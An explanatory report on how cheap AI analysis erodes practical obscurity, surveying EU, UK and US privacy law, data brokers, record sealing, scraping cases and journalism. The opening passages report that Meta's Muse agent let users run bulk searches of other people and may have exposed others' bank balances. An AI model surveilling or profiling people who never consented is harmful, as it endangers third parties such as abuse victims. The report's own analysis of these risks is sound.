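Meta does not offer outsiders a general API for searching posts, so other companies' assistants cannot search Facebook and Instagram the way Muse can. This restriction had protected users from bulk searches, until Muse let anyone with access to it run them. Meta's terms forbid using its AI to invade privacy or conduct surveillance. Muse's main built-in safeguards, such as asking permission before sensitive actions, protect the person using it, and nobody asks permission from the people it searches for.

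MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) describes an investigation that Montana's attorney general opened after reports that Muse builds profiles of its users and may have shown some of them other people's bank balances. His office has demanded documents about any profile Muse creates "for every person in the user's life", which could include people who have never used Muse.

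Testing before release could reveal such abilities earlier. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, about one of the company's models, judges the remaining risk acceptable in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. The testers expected the model to be "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, so Meta added some. Intrusive profiling is not one of the three areas, though it would be fairly easy to test, since Paleka and colleagues and Lin and colleagues have both done so with volunteers. A company could count how many correct facts a model finds per dollar with its safeguards on, then set a level above which it would not release the model.

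### Whether small obstacles are worth having

Supporters of such measures argue that most snooping is casual or done in bulk, and that requiring a little extra effort discourages both. Research on censorship offers evidence that small obstacles have large effects. The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues in *Censored* (2018) that China's internet controls work largely by making forbidden material inconvenient to reach. Software for getting round them was available, but only about one in twenty of the city residents she surveyed had used it. Many of the others may simply not have been interested in foreign websites, just as most people have little interest in a stranger's old forum posts.

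Small obstacles also matter more when analysis is cheap. In the a = 1 population from the start of the report, adding $8 to the cost of a $2,000 investigation reduces the number of people worth investigating from 500 to 498. If an investigation costs $2, the same $8 reduces the number from 500,000 to 100,000. But adding $8 is difficult. By the estimates above, Reddit's price adds a fifth of a cent per target, and Twitter's limit adds about a cent unless the website detects fake accounts quickly.

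Opponents object that the burden falls mostly on honest people. The evidence for this is strong: the closure of Apollo, the abandoned Twitter studies, the gaps in the Internet Archive and the volunteers whose profiles Claude and ChatGPT refused to compile. Companies also have commercial reasons to restrict access, even when they cite privacy. Reddit sells its posts to AI developers, so its API limits protect its income as well as its users.

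The most worthwhile obstacles seem to be those that ordinary users seldom meet, such as detecting an account that opens thousands of profiles or monitoring for a customer who tries to identify hundreds of forum users. A limit of 600 posts a day doesn't qualify, because ordinary users reach it too often. These measures do little for a woman whose former partner is looking for her one account, because he can read everything on it without coming near a rate limit, and he will keep asking after an assistant refuses.

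## Legal limits on finding and using information about people

A former partner who gets past every technical obstacle may still face legal ones. The law can punish him for what he does with a woman's address, stop companies from selling it to him, or keep it out of public files. However, privacy laws often apply only to information about an identifiable person, and in Europe, whether someone is identifiable depends on how much effort it would take to identify them.

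### Definitions that measure effort

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage at the front of the regulation, a person is identifiable if someone is reasonably likely to use available means to identify them, given the cost, time and technology involved. British law kept this wording. The UK regulator's guidance, *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* (ICO), concludes that the cheaper and more feasible a method of identification becomes, the more seriously an organisation should take it.

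Falling costs therefore weaken practical obscurity but can extend legal protection, because a dataset without names may start to count as personal data.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), first applied the test in detail in *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), a dispute over website logs. German government websites stored visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify a connection to the internet. Breyer's address changed with each connection, and only his internet provider could link it to his name. The German court asked whether it was enough that somebody could identify him, or whether the website's operator had to be able to.

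SCL's *Breyer* quotes the court's view that a person is not identifiable if identification is illegal or would take "a disproportionate effort in terms of time, cost and man-power". But if there had been a cyberattack, the German government could have used legal channels to get Breyer's name from his internet provider, so its logs were personal data. A faster computer would have made no difference, because identifying Breyer depended on a legal procedure.

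Analysis matters more in *EDPS v SRB*. In 2017 the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing EU banks, took over Banco Popular in Spain. It later invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation, and passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte with a code in place of each name. Several people complained that nobody had told them. The CJEU explains in its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal* (2025), that such data need not be personal for everyone who holds them. The comments could be anonymous for Deloitte while remaining personal for the board, which kept the key to the codes. The board still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty arose when it collected their comments.

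In the full judgment, the CJEU also held that the data are anonymous for the recipient only if the recipient cannot identify the writers by other means, such as comparing the comments with other information. That condition is getting harder to meet. The comments were opinions in the shareholders' own words, and when the board sent them, matching their style or details to named people would have taken a specialist. A recipient can now try it with a language model.

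The court has also considered how skilled the imagined investigator should be. *OC v Commission* (2024) concerned a press release that described a researcher without naming her. The court judged the text from the perspective of investigative journalists because a press release is written for journalists, according to the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators. Investigative journalists are better at research than the average person, but that difference matters less if anyone can buy several hours' worth of an investigator's work for $16, as in the test by Paleka and colleagues.

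### The attempt to change the EU definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the holder-by-holder approach into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The board of European data protection regulators and the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions urged lawmakers to reject the change, saying it would narrow the definition of personal data beyond what the court had decided (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

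Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) defended it. The piece also supported Article 41a, which would have let the Commission specify when data with names replaced by codes fall outside the GDPR. It argued that without this provision, the regulators who enforce the GDPR would also decide what the GDPR covers.

The governments disagreed, and their negotiating position, announced on October 21 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Marina Kaljurand, who is helping to draft the European Parliament's position, also opposes changing it (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). The Parliament has yet to agree on its position. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt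 Näringsliv, reported in December that a split in the largest party group had paused the Parliament's talks.

Supporters of the change are right that the court already judges each holder separately. The risk in the proposal is that a company could conclude that it can't identify anyone and never reassess, even though each new model makes it better able to identify people.

### American and British tests

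American health privacy law gives hospitals two ways to de-identify patient records. Under Safe Harbor, a hospital removes a list of identifiers and must not actually know that the remaining details could identify someone. Under the other method, a qualified expert certifies that there is only a "very small" risk that the expected recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The rule sets no number for "very small" and no expiry date for the certificate, though some experts limit theirs to a few years.

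The British regulator recommends imagining a "motivated intruder". Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes this person as reasonably competent, willing to make enquiries, and able to use the internet, libraries and public documents. The intruder isn't assumed to have hacking skills or specialist equipment.

| Test | Question | Effect of cheaper analysis |
|---|---|---|
| EU and UK definition | Is anyone reasonably likely to identify the person? | More data count as personal |
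| US fixed list | Has the hospital removed the listed identifiers? | None, unless the hospital knows that someone is identifiable |
| US expert finding | Is the risk very small? | Alters the next certificate but not the last one |
| UK motivated intruder | Would a determined amateur succeed? | The amateur becomes more capable |

A small clinic can follow the fixed list without hiring a statistician, and an inspector can check whether it did. But the list does not change when a model becomes able to identify patients from their stories. A test based on the effort needed to identify someone takes such advances into account, but its outcome is less certain. *Between nuance and caution*, a commentary on the SRB judgment, warns against letting this test become a series of subjective judgments that ignore established statistical methods.

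### How a dataset becomes personal data

Suppose a European university published 1,000 interviews with hospital staff in 2021, after removing the names. An investigator at that time would have spent ten hours on each interview and identified 4% of the speakers. At $72 an hour, investigating the whole collection would have cost $720,000 and identified 40 people, or $18,000 per person. The university could reasonably have called that a disproportionate effort.

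By 2026 an AI agent can try to identify the person in each interview for 50 cents. Li's attempts on the interviews with scientists cost no more than that. If the success rate is still 4%, identifying the same 40 people costs $500, or $12.50 each. The files haven't changed, but it is now hard to argue that nobody is reasonably likely to identify these people. Since nobody knows in advance which 40 people can be identified, the university should treat the whole collection as personal data.

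Each organisation that holds a copy has to notice this for itself. The ICO requires an organisation that treats data as anonymous to document its reasons and keep the decision under review as technology changes. The EDPB's more lenient draft describes periodic reassessment only as good practice, and does not expect anyone who followed the 2014 advice it replaces to assess the data again. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that the regulators took comments until October 30, so the draft may still change.

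A charity that downloaded the interviews in 2022 may therefore hold personal data without realising it. The staff who gave the interviews are even less likely to find out, because the university may have deleted their contact details and the GDPR does not require it to identify people again just to comply with the law. Because the attack is cheap, the university could run the $500 test itself once a year and withdraw the files when the test starts to succeed, but the charity would still have its copy.

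### Closing or restricting public files

Many American states let people have old convictions sealed. Courts and police usually keep the record, but the public can no longer see it. J. J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found in 2020 that people in Michigan who had convictions set aside earned over 22% more within a year than expected from their earlier wages. But only 6.5% of eligible people had a conviction set aside within five years, because they had to apply.

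Pennsylvania began sealing many records automatically in 2019, and other states followed. But Amanda Agan and colleagues reported in 2024 that several laws that remove records did not improve people's employment on average. The exception was work for gig platforms, which often run a background check but hold no interview. People who applied to clear their records in Michigan may have been about to look for better jobs anyway. A record may also do its damage in the first years, before anyone seals it.

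Sealing a criminal record works best when an employer relies on an official check. An employer who searches the web may still find a newspaper report of the conviction.

Other rules leave a file public but make people travel to read it. In federal immigration and social security cases, the parties can read everything online, while outsiders can read only the list of filings and the judge's decisions online and have to visit the courthouse for the rest. Half a day there costs $288 at the investigators' rate, which would discourage most curious neighbours. A company that copies files in bulk pays far less for each, about $6 at the same rate if an employee can scan one in five minutes.

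No study seems to have measured how many people this restriction protects. The burden on reporters is clearer, because a reporter covering immigration detentions across the country would have to visit dozens of courthouses. In January 2025 the federal appeals court in Richmond upheld a similar restriction in Virginia, which let lawyers but not journalists read civil court files remotely.

### Data brokers and home addresses

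California has tried to make it easier for people to remove themselves from data brokers' databases. Previously, a resident had to find each company and send it a request. When Consumer Reports tested removal from 13 people-search sites in 2024, volunteers' own requests removed 70% of their listings, while paid removal services removed between 6% and 68%. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, wrote to every broker registered in the state, and more than 40% did not answer.

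Since January 2026, Californians have been able to send a single deletion request to every registered data broker through a state website. Since August, brokers have had to check the site at least every 45 days, delete the data of anyone who has made a request, and keep deleting new data about them. A broker that ignores a request owes $200 a day, so one that ignored 10,000 requests for 30 days would owe $60 million. It is too early to know how many listings this will remove, and brokers that never registered may not comply.

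Brokers may also keep information from public records, such as voter files. Even if they deleted everything, an AI agent could collect much of it again from the original sources. The system would then raise the price of finding someone from a few dollars for a ready-made report to perhaps $16 for an agent's search, which could still deter a casual searcher.

New Jersey protects a smaller group more strongly. In July 2020 a lawyer who had once appeared before the federal judge Esther Salas, and had compiled a dossier on her, went to her house and killed her son, Daniel Anderl. Under Daniel's Law, judges, prosecutors, police officers and their families can demand that a website or company remove their home address within ten business days. A court can award at least $1,000 for each violation.

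Since 2023, people covered by the law have been able to transfer their claims. Atlas Data Privacy took over the claims of about 19,000 people and sued well over 100 businesses. At $1,000 a person, one defendant could owe $19 million, so companies have a strong reason to comply. The defendants say the law violates their freedom of speech. A federal judge rejected that argument in November 2024, and they appealed. The following year, a judge in West Virginia struck down a similar law. None of this shows whether the law has reduced attacks on judges, and attacks are too rare for a few years of figures to show it.

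Daniel's Law has already restricted what a journalist could publish. Charlie Kratovil, a local editor, found that the police director of New Brunswick lived about two hours' drive from the city. He wanted to publish the exact address as proof and received a warning under the law. New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled against him in 2025, but he could still name the town, which was enough to show how far away the director lived.

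### Bans on re-identification and face collection

Since 2018 it has been a crime in the UK to knowingly or recklessly re-identify people in de-identified data without the permission of the organisation responsible for the data. The penalty is a fine. The Data Protection Act gives defences for journalism and other work in the public interest, and it protects researchers who test a dataset's safety if they report what they find, normally within 72 hours.

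The offence seems to have led to no reported prosecutions, and someone who re-identifies a patient at home leaves little evidence. It probably deters companies and universities best, because their lawyers would forbid the attempt. It may not cover pseudonymous accounts, because it concerns data that somebody has processed to hide a person's identity, and a forum user who picks a false name has not obviously done that. Australia proposed a similar offence in 2016, after researchers in Melbourne found a flaw in a released health dataset. Critics warned that it would deter the people who discover such flaws, and the bill lapsed.

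Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the sale or use of AI systems that build or expand face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping, meaning automated copying, of pictures from the internet or security cameras. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Before the ban, Italy, Greece and France had each fined Clearview AI €20 million for this practice under the GDPR, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, denied that European law applied to it, and regulators have struggled to collect the fines.

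An Illinois law had a more visible effect because it lets individuals sue companies that collect their facial data without consent. In 2022, Clearview settled a lawsuit under that law by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies across the United States, though it could still sell access to police.

### Public information and the law of scraping

About 20 American states have general privacy laws, which typically exempt publicly available information. California's exemption covers government records and anything a business reasonably believes was lawfully made public by the person concerned or by widely distributed media. Most of the information in a dossier would be exempt.

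Legislators had constitutional reasons for this. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. The Court treated creating and sharing information as speech, and a law against compiling public facts would face the same objection.

In a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general limited the exemption for public information, concluding that an inference a business draws about someone to build a profile is personal information even if it comes from public sources. If a woman asked a data broker for her information, the broker would not have to disclose her public posts, but it would have to disclose that it had inferred from them that she was pregnant. This rule is better suited to cheap analysis than the basic exemption is because it covers the result of the analysis, though she has to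 know which business to ask.

The GDPR makes no general exception for public information. In 2019 Poland's regulator fined a company that had copied data on millions of business owners from public registers without telling most of them. The company had emailed about 90,000 people, more than 12,000 of whom objected, and argued that it could not afford to post letters to the rest. A court later told the regulator to recalculate the fine but upheld much of the duty to inform. The GDPR does exempt purely personal or household activities, so it may not cover a man who investigates his neighbour and tells nobody.

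American courts have mostly treated scraping as a dispute between businesses. A company called hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were about to resign, and sold the predictions to their employers. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that the copying probably did not break the federal law against computer hacking, because anyone could open the pages. LinkedIn then won because hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the employees were not parties to the case.

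The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue in *The Great Scrape* that decades of lawsuits have left the legality of scraping unclear, and that most of those lawsuits concerned property and contracts. They want the law to treat the scraping of personal data as a form of surveillance and to require a legitimate basis for it, with more freedom for scraping in the public interest. Under their proposal, a website that failed to prevent scraping would breach its duty to keep data secure.

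Europe has already applied a duty of that kind. In 2022 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €265 million after scrapers collected the details of more than 500 million Facebook users. European regulators adopted guidelines on scraping for generative AI in July 2026, according to IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026).

Solove and Hartzog concede that a complete ban on scraping would damage search engines, research and journalism, and that the web would suffer if each company walled off its data. Their proposed duty to secure data against scrapers could have much the same effect, because a platform that risks a large fine for admitting scrapers, but no penalty for excluding researchers, will keep both out. The proposal would work better if platforms also had to admit researchers and journalists.

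### Obscurity or openness

Hartzog and Evan Selinger want the law to protect obscurity as an interest in its own right, because people need it to speak, protest and form relationships without creating a permanent record. They propose different rules for different dangers, including an outright ban on face recognition because they expect any exception to spread. Chinmayi Sharma, Thomas Kadri and Sam Adler propose letting victims of abuse remove themselves from every data broker's database with one request. This would give victims, who are in danger far more often than judges, similar protection to what judges receive.

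David Ardia, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, argues that the First Amendment limits how far courts can go to make their records obscure again. The public has a constitutional right to attend most trials and read many court papers, so it can see how judges and prosecutors behave. In 1982 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that closed the courtroom whenever a child testified about a sexual offence. The Court accepted that the reason for closing it was strong, but required judges to decide case by case.

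By the same reasoning, a judge could seal one child's medical report, but a law closing every divorce file would be hard to defend. Courts have often put these files online unread because reviewing each one takes staff time. Software that finds sensitive passages for a clerk to check could reduce that time. The Virginia ruling also leaves courts free to keep a record open without putting it online for everyone.

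The science fiction writer David Brin rejects attempts to restore obscurity. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he argues that the powerful will get surveillance tools regardless of the law, so restrictions will mainly keep everyone else from using them. He wants ordinary people to be able to watch the powerful, and to know who is watching them.

Norway has tried something like this with its public tax records. Anyone could search them online anonymously until 2014, when the government began to identify searchers to the people they looked up. Searches then fell from 16.5 million to about 2 million a year. The economist Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that online access before the change had widened the happiness gap between rich and poor Norwegians by 29%, but another study found that business owners had reported about 3% more income during that period.

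Notifying people of who had looked them up prevented most searches made out of idle curiosity while keeping the records open, which supports Brin. But it worked because every search went through one official website that identified the user. When an AI agent reads copies of public pages, the person concerned is not notified. Critics also point out that mutual exposure does not make people equal, since a student who knows an immigration officer's name still cannot detain the officer.

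### The disciplined doctors

In 2016 the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* investigated how often American doctors kept their licences after sexual misconduct. State medical boards published their disciplinary orders, but on separate websites and often in vague language. The newspaper used programs to collect more than 100,000 documents and machine learning to score each one for signs of sexual misconduct. Reporters then read the 6,000 or so most likely cases. At ten minutes per document, this was about six months' work for one person, compared with about eight years for the full collection. The reporters found that boards had disciplined more than 2,400 doctors for sexual misconduct involving patients since 1999, and that about half of those doctors still had a licence.

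A ban on bulk copying would have prevented this investigation, because the reporters could not know which orders mattered until a program had read them all. A rule requiring the doctors' consent would have protected the guilty ones. The newspaper could still have published under a rule that forbade using compiled records to threaten people, to sell their home addresses or to reject them for jobs without telling them, because its findings concerned professional conduct that patients had good reason to know about. Such a rule would treat a blogger doing the same work the same way, so a court would not have to decide who counts as a journalist.

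The same programs could have searched the same orders for doctors treated for addiction or depression. An insurer or a blackmailer might pay for that list. The two projects look identical until somebody uses the results, so only a rule on use can allow one and prohibit the other. The weakness of such a rule is that misuse may never come to light. A doctor turned down for a job because of an old illness would probably hear only that another candidate was stronger.

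The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires an employer who buys a background report to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it, so the applicant can dispute mistakes. The law is based on the assumption that employers get such reports from specialist companies, since gathering the information used to be too much work to do in-house. An employer who uses an AI agent to research an applicant doesn't buy a report, so they generally don't have to give the applicant a copy of what the agent finds.
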